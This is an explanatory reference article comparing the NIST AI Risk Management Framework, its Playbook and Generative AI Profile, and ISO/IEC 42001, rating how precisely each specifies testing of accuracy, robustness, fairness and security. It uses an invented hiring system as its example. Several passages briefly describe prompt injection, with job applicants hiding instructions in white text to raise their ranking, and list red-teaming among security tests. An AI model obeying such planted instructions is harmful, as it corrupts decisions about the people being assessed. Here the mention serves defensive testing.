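# AI risk management frameworks compared: what they require and how far they specify technical testing

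## What is an AI risk management framework, and what does it mean to verify an AI system?

An AI risk management framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should find, assess and handle the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. Government agencies, standards bodies and AI companies publish these documents under names such as framework, standard, profile and checklist, and most are voluntary. Some mainly cover an organisation's policies, duties and records. Others cover the AI system itself, and a few describe how to measure whether it works.

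Suppose a retail company buys an AI system that sorts job applications into a shortlist and a rejection pile, and the board tells staff to "manage its risks". Managers might take this to mean deciding who answers for the system, writing a policy on when recruiters may overrule it, making sure the contract obliges the vendor to report faults, and giving rejected applicants a way to complain. Engineers might take it to mean measuring how often the system rejects people an experienced recruiter would have interviewed, and whether it rejects older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones. They might also check whether a spelling mistake changes the outcome, or whether applicants can raise their ranking by hiding text in the file. Either group could finish its work without the other's, leaving the system untested or nobody responsible for acting on the test results.

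### Four kinds of document

An outcome framework describes the results an organisation should achieve and leaves the organisation to choose how to achieve them. The best-known example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups its outcomes under four functions, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". NIST wrote it for organisations of every size and sector to adopt in varying degrees.

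A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation makes policy, assigns duties, checks its own work and improves. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it, but the certificate covers the organisation, not its products. If the vendor of the job-application system is certified, the retailer learns something about how the vendor works, but nothing directly about the system's ranking.

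A self-assessment checklist is a list of questions that a team answers about its own system. An expert group set up by the European Commission published one in 2020, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The team does not have to show its answers to anyone outside the organisation.

A technical test standard is for the people who examine the product. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing, whose first part covers general concepts, gives engineers a common vocabulary along with processes and techniques for designing tests. It applies to all kinds of software. Standards specifically for testing AI are newer.

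Some documents don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. NIST AI 200-2, a draft from the summer of 2026, contains a four-stage method for an organisation to build its own assessment and design its own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The developers of the most capable AI models also publish safety frameworks, in which each company writes the commitments it will apply to itself.

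ISO/IEC refers to the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national bodies. Their joint subcommittee for AI is SC 42. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a proposed standard on AI testing shows how a text reaches SC 42. NIST collects comments, writes a "zero draft" and submits it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts the project, the members settle the text by consensus, and NIST has no more say than an ordinary contributor.

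None of these bodies can oblige a retailer to do anything. Organisations follow their documents anyway, partly because customers want them to. A buyer can make a standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. NIST expects a shared approach to verifying systems to simplify communication between the parties, decisions inside a company and the management of suppliers. Organisations also fear the consequences if something goes wrong. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, sees potential for one voluntary NIST profile to become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. That is a forecast about a single draft, from a firm that advises companies on such matters, but it is plausible because a court could use a published framework to decide what a careful company would have done.

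US federal documents now use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to make the change (NIST, *Super intelligence*). According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order gives SI the legal definition that AI already had, so both terms cover the same systems, and some agencies still use both.

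### The life cycle of an AI system

Risks arise at different points in the life of a system, and most frameworks attach their requirements to stages. The stages here follow ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard, whose full title is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A shortlist of applicants is such an output. The standard divides the life cycle into eight stages, which for the retailer would look roughly like this:

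| Stage | The job-application system |
|---|---|
| Inception | The retailer works out what it needs, what could go wrong, and whether ordinary software would do |
| Design and development | The vendor gathers past applications, trains a model on them and builds the product |
| Verification and validation | Vendor and retailer check the product against its specification and against the retailer's needs |
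| Deployment | The retailer connects the system to its recruitment software |
| Operation and monitoring | The system sorts real applications while staff watch for faults and complaints |
| Continuous validation | Engineers keep testing the model on fresh applications |
| Re-evaluation | The retailer reviews the results and may ask the vendor for changes |
| Retirement | The retailer switches the system off or replaces it, and deals with the stored data |

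Life cycle stages can repeat, and a system can return to an earlier stage, as when it fails verification and goes back to design. Engineers test the model before deployment, as part of verification, and again after deployment, as part of continuous validation. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338, explains the stages in more detail. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024).

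The two standards differ slightly on that second round of testing. A diagram in ISO/IEC 22989 ties continuous validation to systems that keep learning while in use. ISO/IEC 5338 does not limit it to those systems, since a model that never changes can still get worse. The inputs may change (data drift), as when applicants start writing their letters with a chatbot and the letters no longer resemble those in the training data. Or the right answer may change (concept drift), as when the retailer opens an online shop and the experience it used to look for matters less.

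Different organisations can own different stages, as when a vendor designs and develops a system that a retailer operates. NIST counts this among the obstacles to evaluating AI, because the developer may not know how customers will use the model, and those customers lack the developer's technical insight.

Other papers divide the life cycle differently, so stage names do not always match across documents. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has four stages before any testing starts, the first of which covers whether an AI component would bring a net benefit. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025) places replacing a model with a better one under maintenance, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 places it under retirement.

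### Evaluation, testing, verification and validation

Standards distinguish between testing, evaluation, verification and validation, though the words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech. NIST abbreviates the set to TEVV and defines each term in its 2025 outline.

Evaluation, the broadest of these terms, means determining whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria, using a clear and documented method. The result may be expressed in numbers or words. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification establishes that a product meets the specification its builders worked to, and validation establishes that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, a quality management standard. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, and means determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly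 specified, repeatable procedure. User surveys and interviews can be part of an evaluation, but they are not tests in this sense.

An example with invented figures shows how the four fit together. The vendor's specification is that the system should agree with a panel of recruiters on at least 90% of applications. Engineers test the system by following a written procedure: they run it on 2,000 applications that the panel has already sorted and count 1,840 agreements, or 92%. When they compare this result with the required 90% and conclude that the system passes, they have verified it on that point.

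The retailer, however, hires mostly for warehouses and shop floors, and the vendor's 2,000 applications came from office jobs. The retailer tests the system on 300 applications from its own files, and the system agrees with the retailer's recruiters on 222 of them, or 74%. The recruiters also say in interviews that the system seems to mark down short applications typed on a phone, which is how most warehouse staff apply. The retailer concludes that the system does not suit its purpose. This process is validation, and here it used both a test and interviews. Evaluation covers the whole process, including the retailer's comparison of rival vendors before buying.

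The same system can correctly pass verification and fail validation. A vendor can verify a system without knowing who the customer is, but validation, as NIST points out, depends on knowing the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements. When a vendor says it has "tested" a product, the buyer therefore still has to find out which specification it was tested against and for whose use.

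If the 300 applications are a random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about five percentage points, so the true rate of agreement probably lies between 69% and 79%. NIST warns that AI evaluations will often yield likelihoods like this instead of definite measures, and that results hold only for a time. Neither percentage shows that the system finds people who do the job well, because the test uses the recruiters' decisions as a proxy for that. If the recruiters are prejudiced, a system that shares their prejudice will score higher.

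The terms "validation data" and "formal verification" can mislead newcomers. People who build machine learning models use "validation data" to mean the examples on which they compare and adjust versions of a model, and "test data" to mean the examples they hold back until the end. Neither term implies that anyone has validated the product for a customer. "Formal verification" means mathematically proving that a system has some property, which NIST considers generally out of reach for large models. Verification in the standards' sense is less demanding, and the evidence for it is usually a set of test results.

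### Checks on processes and tests of the system

An auditor visits the retailer with a list that includes the item "The organisation shall test the system for bias before deployment and keep the results." The auditor asks for the results, finds a dated and signed report, and marks the item as fulfilled. The report might show that the system treats men and women alike, or that women with the same qualifications reach the shortlist half as often. The mark is the same in both cases because the auditor has checked a process, and only the engineers who wrote the report have examined the system.

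In this report, technical verification means all testing, verification and validation of properties of the AI system itself, such as accuracy, fairness and security. It does not include checks on an organisation's paperwork and procedures.

Process checks matter because somebody has to decide what to test, and a bad decision can spoil a technically flawless result. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to assess the security of an AI system but examines only the model. The findings would miss the surrounding infrastructure and so would not reflect the security of the system. The retailer would make the same mistake if it tested the ranking model but not the web form through which strangers upload files. Results also go out of date, so somebody has to order the next test. A good process makes useful tests more likely, but its existence is not evidence of what the tests would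 find.

### Level of specification

Two documents can both require "testing" but give engineers very different amounts of guidance. This reference compares them using its own scale, the level of specification, which rates how one document treats one property from 0 to 4. The example uses five invented sentences about robustness, the degree to which a system keeps performing when its inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or by attack.

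- Level 0, silent: "The organisation shall name a manager who is responsible for the AI system."
- Level 1, names the property: "AI systems should be robust."
- Level 2, requires a test and a record: "The organisation shall test the robustness of the AI system before deployment and record the results."
- Level 3, describes a test method or metric: "The organisation shall introduce spelling errors into 5% of the words in 1,000 applications, run the system on both versions, and report how many applications move on or off the shortlist."
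- Level 4, sets an acceptance threshold, the value that a result must reach for the system to pass: "The organisation shall carry out the spelling-error test on 1,000 applications and shall not deploy the system if more than 20 of them move on or off the shortlist."

At level 1 a company can declare that it complies without doing any work. At level 2 it must run a test but can choose an easy one, so nobody can compare its results with those of a competitor that chose a hard one. At level 3 the results can be compared. At level 4 an outsider with access to the system could repeat the test and say whether the system passes.

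A high level does not mean that a requirement is good. The level 4 sentence above is precise about typing errors but does not address applicants who hide instructions in white text. A threshold of 20 may also be far too lax for one employer and needlessly strict for another. NIST is leaving such detail out of its planned testing standard because it considers the field to be changing too fast.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) uses a similar scale to grade how national policies treat development and testing, from no consideration, through "some guidelines", to clear requirements that include validation and verification. Its grades describe how thoroughly a policy covers a whole stage of the life cycle, while the level of specification applies to a single property. One document can therefore be at level 3 for accuracy and level 1 for fairness.

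## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask of an organisation?

The first document to rate on that scale is AI RMF 1.0, NIST's outcome framework. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce it as a resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It published the final text on 26 January 2023, according to *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023).

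The framework is voluntary, and NIST issues no certificate for following it. It contains few specifics, partly because it has to apply to organisations as different as a hospital that uses AI to read scans and a retailer that uses it to sort job applications.

The framework has two parts. Part 1 explains how to think about AI risk and sets out the characteristics of a trustworthy system. Part 2, the Core, contains the outcomes, which NIST sorts into four functions, 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

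| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, duties and procedures | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Evaluates the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks | 4 | 13 |

A subcategory is usually a sentence or two describing an outcome the organisation should achieve. Each has a number, so "Measure 2.11" means the eleventh subcategory in the second category of Measure. NIST uses these numbers to refer to single outcomes in its crosswalks to ISO standards.

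NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lets users select only some of its categories. Once they have set up a governance structure, they may also perform the functions in any order, though NIST expects most of them to start with Map and go on to Measure or Manage. The actions "do not constitute a checklist". This flexibility makes it hard to say what would count as failing to follow the framework, since a company can say it uses the framework whether it has worked through nine subcategories or all 72.

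### The characteristics of a trustworthy system

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics.

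NIST places both accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable", and takes its definitions from an ISO/IEC vocabulary. Accuracy is the closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". For the retailer's system, the accepted values are the recruiters' decisions, so the system counts as accurate if it decides as they would. NIST extends robustness to uses that nobody anticipated.

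A secure system keeps its data and functions confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. Resilience, which NIST pairs with security, is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. NIST does not formally define fairness because ideas of fairness differ between cultures and may change with the application. It also warns that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities.

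NIST says an accuracy figure should always come with a clearly defined test set that represents the expected use, and details of the test method. The 92% agreement that the vendor measured on office-job applications would fall short of this for a retailer that hires warehouse staff, because the test set does not represent its applicants.

NIST leaves both the choice of metrics and their "precise threshold values" to human judgment, so the framework does not reach level 4 for any property. NIST takes a similar approach in its outline for a testing standard. Part of the reason is that the characteristics can conflict. A model that people can interpret easily may predict less accurately, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. According to NIST, analysis can show that such a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values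 at stake.

### One system through the four functions

Suppose the retailer applies the whole framework to its job-application system, starting with Govern.

Most of Govern concerns the organisation and would apply to any AI system it bought. The retailer records which laws apply, including those on discrimination in hiring (Govern 1.1), and sets rules for how much risk management a system needs (1.3). It starts an inventory of its AI systems (1.6) and writes a procedure for taking them out of service (1.7). Its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk in development and deployment (2.3). Because an outside vendor supplies the product, the retailer also needs a policy on third-party risks and, if it rates the system as high-risk, a plan for handling failures of the vendor's system (6.1 and 6.2). Govern leaves the retailer with policies, an inventory and a list of people with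 duties, but these documents contain no information about how well the system works.

In the Map function, staff describe this particular system and its setting. They record its purpose, its users and where the retailer will use it (Map 1.1), how much risk the organisation tolerates (1.5), the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output (2.2), and what losses its errors could cause (3.2). They also estimate the likelihood and size of each impact on people (5.1). One entry might concern a qualified warehouse applicant who types a short application on a phone and never reaches a recruiter. Staff also have to prepare for testing by identifying questions of experimental design and considering whether the available data are representative (2.3).

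This description should give the retailer enough information for what NIST calls an initial go/no-go decision. The retailer could stop the project here, for instance because a simple form with three questions about shifts and driving licences would be enough.

If it goes ahead, the staff move on to Measure, where they choose a way to measure each risk on the list, carry out the evaluations and document the methods and results. They would record the 74% agreement on the retailer's own applications here, along with the recruiters' remarks about short applications.

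In the Manage function, the organisation uses the results to make a second go/no-go decision and to plan how it will treat the risks and monitor the system. Under Manage 1.1, someone determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. Given a result of 74%, the responsible executive could cancel the purchase, limit the system to office jobs or send it back to the vendor for retraining. NIST also lists accepting a risk as a possible response (1.3), so the executive could deploy the system for both office and warehouse jobs and document the reasons. The retailer then records the remaining risks (1.4), gives someone the means and the duty to switch the system off if it does not work as intended (2.4), and implements a monitoring plan that includes appeals and incident response (4.1).

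### Measure, subcategory by subcategory

NIST asks organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly during operation. Testing should be rigorous, with measures of uncertainty, comparisons to performance benchmarks and formal reporting. The subcategories of the framework's Measure function describe this in more detail.

Under Measure 1.1, an organisation selects metrics for the risks it found in Map, starting with the most significant. It also documents the risks and characteristics that "will not – or cannot – be measured". This record is one of the more useful things the framework asks for, because it shows what was left out. If the retailer never examines how the system treats applicants with foreign qualifications, a reader of the file can see that. However, NIST doesn't limit the length of the list, so an organisation could list an awkward risk there instead of measuring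 it. Under Measure 1.2, the organisation regularly checks whether its metrics still suit their purpose.

Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A colleague from another team is therefore enough. The retailer's own analysts qualify because none of them built the system, although they may have recommended buying it. The organisation should consult outside experts, users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which again leaves the decision to the organisation.

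Subcategories 2.1 to 2.4 cover how to run an evaluation. The organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools (2.1), which others would need to repeat the work. If people take part in an evaluation, they should represent the relevant population and have the protections due to research subjects (2.2). The organisation measures performance under conditions similar to those of deployment, "qualitatively or quantitatively" (2.3), so interviews with recruiters might be enough. After deployment, it monitors how the system and its components behave (2.4).

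The next eight subcategories cover the properties of the system one at a time. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Subcategory | Property | Outcome in NIST's terms | Possible evidence for the job-application system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Validity and reliability | "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", with limits on generalisation documented | Results on warehouse applications, and a note that no test covered management posts |
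| 2.6 | Safety | "demonstrated to be safe", within the risk tolerance and able to fail safely | Proof that the system passes unreadable files to a recruiter |
| 2.7 | Security and resilience | "evaluated and documented" | A report on attempts to raise a ranking with hidden text |
| 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | Risks "examined and documented" | A check on whether rejected applicants learn that software sorted them |
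| 2.9 | Explainability | Model "explained, validated, and documented" | A trial of the reasons that the system gives recruiters for a ranking |
| 2.10 | Privacy | Risk "examined and documented" | A search for health details in the system's output |
| 2.11 | Fairness and bias | "evaluated and results are documented" | Shortlisting rates by age and sex |
| 2.12 | Environmental impact | "assessed and documented" | The vendor's estimate of the electricity used in training |

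The framework specifies no test procedure or numerical threshold for any of these outcomes, so it does not settle whether agreement on 74% of applications demonstrates that the system is valid. One company might require 90% agreement across thousands of applications, while another might accept a week's trial and the approval of five recruiters, and both could report that they had achieved Measure 2.5.

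The verbs also differ in strength. The organisation has to demonstrate that the system is valid and safe, so a bad result means the organisation has not achieved the outcome. But it only has to evaluate the system's security and fairness and document what it finds. A retailer that finds a large gap between men and women and files the report has done what Measure 2.11 describes. The finding can stop the deployment only if the executive acts on it under Manage 1.1.

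The framework comes closest to setting an acceptance threshold in its treatment of safety, where the remaining risk must not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. But the organisation sets that tolerance itself, in Map 1.5. It may also perform the framework's functions in any order, so nothing in the framework prevents it from setting the tolerance after it has seen the results.

Under Measure 2.13, the organisation evaluates how effective its evaluation metrics and processes are. The retailer might compare the rankings of people it hired with their supervisors' opinions a year later. If highly ranked hires do no better than others, agreement with the recruiters was a poor metric, however carefully the engineers calculated it. This comparison would still leave out the good applicants the retailer turned away.

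For risks with no usable metric, NIST's outcome in Measure 3.2 is that "risk tracking approaches are considered". For example, older people might stop applying once they hear that software reads the applications first. No test on submitted applications could detect this, but the retailer could ask visitors to its careers page why they left. Managers could arguably meet the outcome by discussing such a survey and rejecting it, since they only have to consider it. Measure 3.3 offers more to people who do apply, because under it the organisation sets up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and feeds what it learns into its metrics.

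### What the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile add

NIST supplements the Core with the AI RMF Playbook, an online collection of suggested actions, questions and further reading for each subcategory. Like the framework, the Playbook is voluntary. Its chapter on testing, NIST's *Measure*, gives engineers more guidance than the Core does, though the amount varies with the property being tested.

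The Playbook suggests checking construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure. "Hireability" is one of NIST's examples of a concept that developers cannot observe directly and so replace with a proxy. The retailer relies on such a proxy when it uses its recruiters' past decisions as the standard. The Playbook also lists common methods for expressing how much a result might vary, such as confidence intervals and bootstrapping, in which analysts recalculate the result on many random resamples of the test data. The range of 69% to 79% around the retailer's result is a confidence interval.

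For robustness, the corresponding action is to "establish or identify, and document robustness measures", which barely goes beyond the Core. NIST gives a little more detail on safety, suggesting stress tests in likely scenarios such as high load or concept drift. For security, it suggests red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses, and metrics such as the time an attacker needs to get past a safeguard.

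The closest the Playbook comes to a test method is its suggested fairness assessment. The team identifies the possible types of harm and the groups that could suffer them, including people who belong to more than one group. It quantifies the harms with a general fairness metric, where appropriate, and with metrics made for the specific context. Then it looks for meaningful differences within and between groups. The general metrics NIST names include demographic parity and equalized odds.

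An invented example shows how much the choice between these two matters. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 are aged 50 or over and 600 are younger. The recruiters consider 120 of the older applicants and 240 of the younger ones qualified. The system shortlists 110 older applicants (27.5%) and 210 younger ones (35%).

Demographic parity compares the two groups' shortlisting rates, which differ by 7.5 percentage points. Equalized odds compares the rates separately for qualified and unqualified applicants. The system shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups (96 of 120 and 192 of 240) and 5% of the unqualified ones (14 of 280 and 18 of 360), so the gap is zero. The retailer could describe the same shortlist as unequal or equal, depending on the metric. Equalized odds also assumes that the recruiters judged correctly who is qualified, so it will not reveal the problem if they underrate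 older people. NIST leaves the organisation to choose the metric, set the difference it will accept and decide what to do if the system exceeds it.

In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. This Generative AI Profile, or NIST AI 600-1, has the same main title as the framework, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). A profile applies the framework's functions and subcategories to a particular setting or technology. This one describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confabulation (confidently stated false content), leaks of personal data and easier access to information about weapons. It covers only risks for which evidence existed when it was written. Under many of the subcategories, it lists numbered suggested actions and notes the risks each action addresses.

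The Profile would apply to the retailer if the vendor had built its product on a large language model. Action MS-2.11-001 comes closest to specifying a test method, because NIST names benchmarks for measuring bias. One is Winogender Schemas, a set of paired sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Researchers use it to test whether changing the pronoun's gender changes whom the system thinks it refers to. Two teams that run the same benchmark in the same way can compare their scores.

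An organisation would learn little about shortlisting from a good score on Winogender, because working out pronouns is a different task from ranking applicants. NIST anticipates this and wants organisations to choose benchmarks that suit the use. It also wants them to document the benchmarks' limitations and any possible overlap with the training data, since a model may do well on questions it has already seen. For business processes that use generative AI to help sort people into categories, such as the retailer's, action MS-2.11-002 adds the same general fairness metrics as the Playbook.

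On security, action MS-2.7-007 lists attacks for red teams to try. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material that a model processes, as applicants do when they hide instructions in white text. The action doesn't specify how many attempts to make or how many successes would be too many. NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks on machine learning provides a fuller vocabulary. NIST (2026) reissued it as a draft in November, with a focus on agentic systems.

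### The draft successor

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to AI RMF 1.0, and asked for public comment. The announcement's illustration shows the same four functions as version 1.0: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In version 1.0, the wording on diversity is most prominent in Govern 3, which covers the workforce, and in Map 1.2, which covers the make-up of the team that studies a system's context. The subcategory nearest to climate change is Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. Removing these references would not by itself change what NIST expects of accuracy or security tests. The effect on fairness is harder to predict, because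 Measure 2.11 covers differences between demographic groups, a subject close to diversity, equity and inclusion.

NIST plans to update the Playbook after it has revised the framework. Until then, the Playbook's suggestions belong to version 1.0.

### Level of specification

The ratings here are for version 1.0, taking into account the Playbook and the Generative AI Profile. A metric or benchmark that NIST offers as one example among several does not count as level 3, because two organisations can choose different ones and get results that can't be compared.

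- Accuracy is at level 2, because an organisation should measure performance in realistic conditions and document the result, but chooses the metric itself.
- Robustness is barely at level 2, because it has no subcategory of its own and NIST asks for evidence of it only as part of validity and safety.
- Fairness is at level 2 and closer to level 3 than the other properties, thanks to the Playbook's assessment steps and the Profile's named benchmarks.
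- Security is at level 2, because an organisation should evaluate it and document the findings, with a list of attacks to try but no procedure for trying them.

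## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate show?

Companies can choose which of NIST's outcomes to pursue, so an outsider can hardly show that a company has failed to follow the framework. The main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, state requirements using the word "shall". An auditor who finds that a company has not met one of these requirements records a nonconformity, which can delay or prevent certification.

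ISO/IEC published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the text unchanged in 2024 as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System*, and the European standards body CEN adopted the ISO/IEC text unchanged in March 2026.

### The management system

Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements for the management system. They share their numbering and much of their wording with other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows one can add AI to its existing routines. The clauses follow the cycle of planning, doing, checking and improving that these standards are based on.

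| Step | Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 Context | Determine the purpose of its AI systems, its own role (such as developer or customer) and the boundaries of the management system |
| Plan | 5 Leadership | Have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| Plan | 6 Planning | Set risk criteria, define how to assess risks and impacts, choose controls and set objectives |
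| Plan | 7 Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
| Do | 8 Operation | Carry out the assessments and put the controls into practice |
| Check | 9 Performance evaluation | Decide what to measure and how, audit itself and report to top management |
| Improve | 10 Improvement | Correct nonconformities and, where needed, remove their causes |

Of these requirements, Clause 9 comes closest to testing. The organisation has to choose methods that "ensure valid results" and keep the results as evidence, but it decides what to measure. It could measure how often the system makes mistakes, or how many employees have completed a training course.

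The AI risk assessment in clause 6 starts from the organisation's objectives. Staff identify what could help or hinder those objectives, estimate the consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and judge how likely each risk is. They then compare the risks with criteria for which risks are acceptable. The organisation writes these criteria itself, as under NIST's framework. For the retailer with the job-application system, the risks might include a discrimination claim, or a warehouse short of staff in December because the system rejected too many people.

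The AI system impact assessment covers what could happen to individuals, groups and societies when the organisation deploys the system, when people use it as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. It would include, for example, the harm to an applicant over 50 who stays out of work for months because several employers use the same product, even if this costs the retailer nothing. The retailer must consider the findings in its risk assessment and repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when it plans significant changes. It doesn't have to publish either assessment.

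ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risks, adapted from ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to it for help in deciding how much risk to accept, and for a way to analyse effects on the organisation, individuals and society in a single process. These references are notes, not requirements, so an organisation may use another method.

ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, has the same role for impact assessments, with guidance on when to do one and how to document it. ISO/IEC 42001 contains a shorter list of things worth recording, including foreseeable misuse, predictable failures and the demographic groups the system applies to. A company cannot get a certificate for following ISO/IEC 42005 or ISO/IEC 23894 alone, according to *What is ISO 42001*, a vendor's guide.

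### Annex A and the Statement of Applicability

An organisation must meet clauses 4 to 10 to get a certificate. Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas, including policy, data, suppliers and the life cycle. The annex is "normative", which in standards means that it forms part of the requirements, and its controls use "shall", but an organisation does not have to adopt all 38.

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. It is also labelled "normative" in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, but the guidance is worded with "should". An organisation must consider the guidance for the controls it needs, but may change it or replace it with its own without justifying this in writing. Annexes C and D are informative, and give examples of objectives and sources of risk and notes on using the standard in different sectors.

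ISO/IEC 42001 sets a fixed sequence for choosing controls. The organisation first decides how to treat the risks it has found and which controls this requires. It then compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked any, and adds its own if Annex A falls short. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Management then approves the treatment plan and accepts the risks that remain.

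The retailer might, with good reason, exclude the control on design and development processes (A.6.1.3), because the vendor builds the product. Excluding verification and validation would be harder to justify, since the retailer mentioned wrongly rejected applicants in its own risk assessment. An organization may leave out a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it, so a shallow assessment can produce a short Statement. The auditor is supposed to catch this, but can only do so by questioning the risk assessment.

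### The life cycle controls

The life cycle (A.6) is the largest area in Annex A, with nine controls. The right-hand column shows what the vendor of the job-application system might keep on file for each control.

| Control | What the organisation must do | Possible record |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.1.2 Objectives | Document objectives for responsible development and build in measures to achieve them | "Treat older and younger applicants alike" |
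| A.6.1.3 Processes | Define and document processes for responsible design and development | A procedure naming who approves each release |
| A.6.2.2 Requirements | Specify and document requirements for new systems and major enhancements | "Agree with a panel of recruiters on 90% of applications" |
| A.6.2.3 Design | Document the design and development | Reasons for the choice of model and training data |
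| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Define and document measures, and specify criteria for their use | A test plan |
| A.6.2.5 Deployment | Document a plan and make sure that the system meets appropriate requirements first | A signed release form |
| A.6.2.6 Operation | Define and document what continued operation needs, including performance monitoring, repairs and updates | A monthly report on errors |
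| A.6.2.7 Technical documentation | Work out what users, partners and authorities need, and provide it | A manual with known error rates |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | A log of every ranking |

Most of these controls call for a document. None of the nine covers retiring an AI system. Annex A mentions this only in a control on staff (A.4.6), under which the organisation records who has the skills for decommissioning. NIST, by contrast, asks for a procedure for taking systems out of service.

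### Control A.6.2.4

The control on testing, A.6.2.4, is a single sentence saying that the organisation "shall define and document verification and validation measures" and "specify criteria for their use". Read literally, it requires a vendor to have a test plan and to decide when the plan applies, but not to carry it out. Other provisions add that duty. Clause 8 requires the organisation to implement the controls it has chosen and monitor whether they work, and A.6.2.5 requires it to ensure that the system meets "appropriate requirements" before deployment. A vendor that wrote a plan but never ran a test would therefore have trouble with an auditor.

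Annex B suggests that the plan could include testing methods and tools, test data and how well they represent the intended use, and the criteria a system must meet before release. It also recommends an evaluation plan that covers the whole system as well as its components. This evaluation plan can use acceptable error rates and a way to check whether people who rely on the output, or are subject to decisions based on it, can interpret it adequately. The organisation should decide how often to evaluate the system, then evaluate it against the documented criteria.

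The point about test data is the most useful part of this guidance for the job-application system, because a vendor that followed it would also test the system with applications for non-office jobs. But the guidance does not specify how many applications would be enough or how closely they must resemble the real ones.

The guidance on monitoring (B.6.2.6) goes further and gives a worked direction for setting a threshold. An organisation might weigh the harm of wrong acceptances against that of wrong rejections, decide that the F1 score is a suitable metric, and set the value it expects the system to reach. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a separate specification, describes the metric. The F1 score combines precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified, with recall, the share of qualified applicants who reach the shortlist:

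F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the system shortlisted 320 people, of whom 288 were qualified, and the recruiters considered 360 applicants qualified in all. Precision is 288 ÷ 320, or 0.90, and recall is 288 ÷ 360, or 0.80, which gives an F1 score of about 0.85. Two vendors could both follow the guidance and still disagree about whether to release the product, if one expects a score of at least 0.80 and the other expects at least 0.90. The guidance recommends basing the expected score on expert advice and on how well people do the task without AI, so a vendor should at least find out how consistently recruiters agree with each other.

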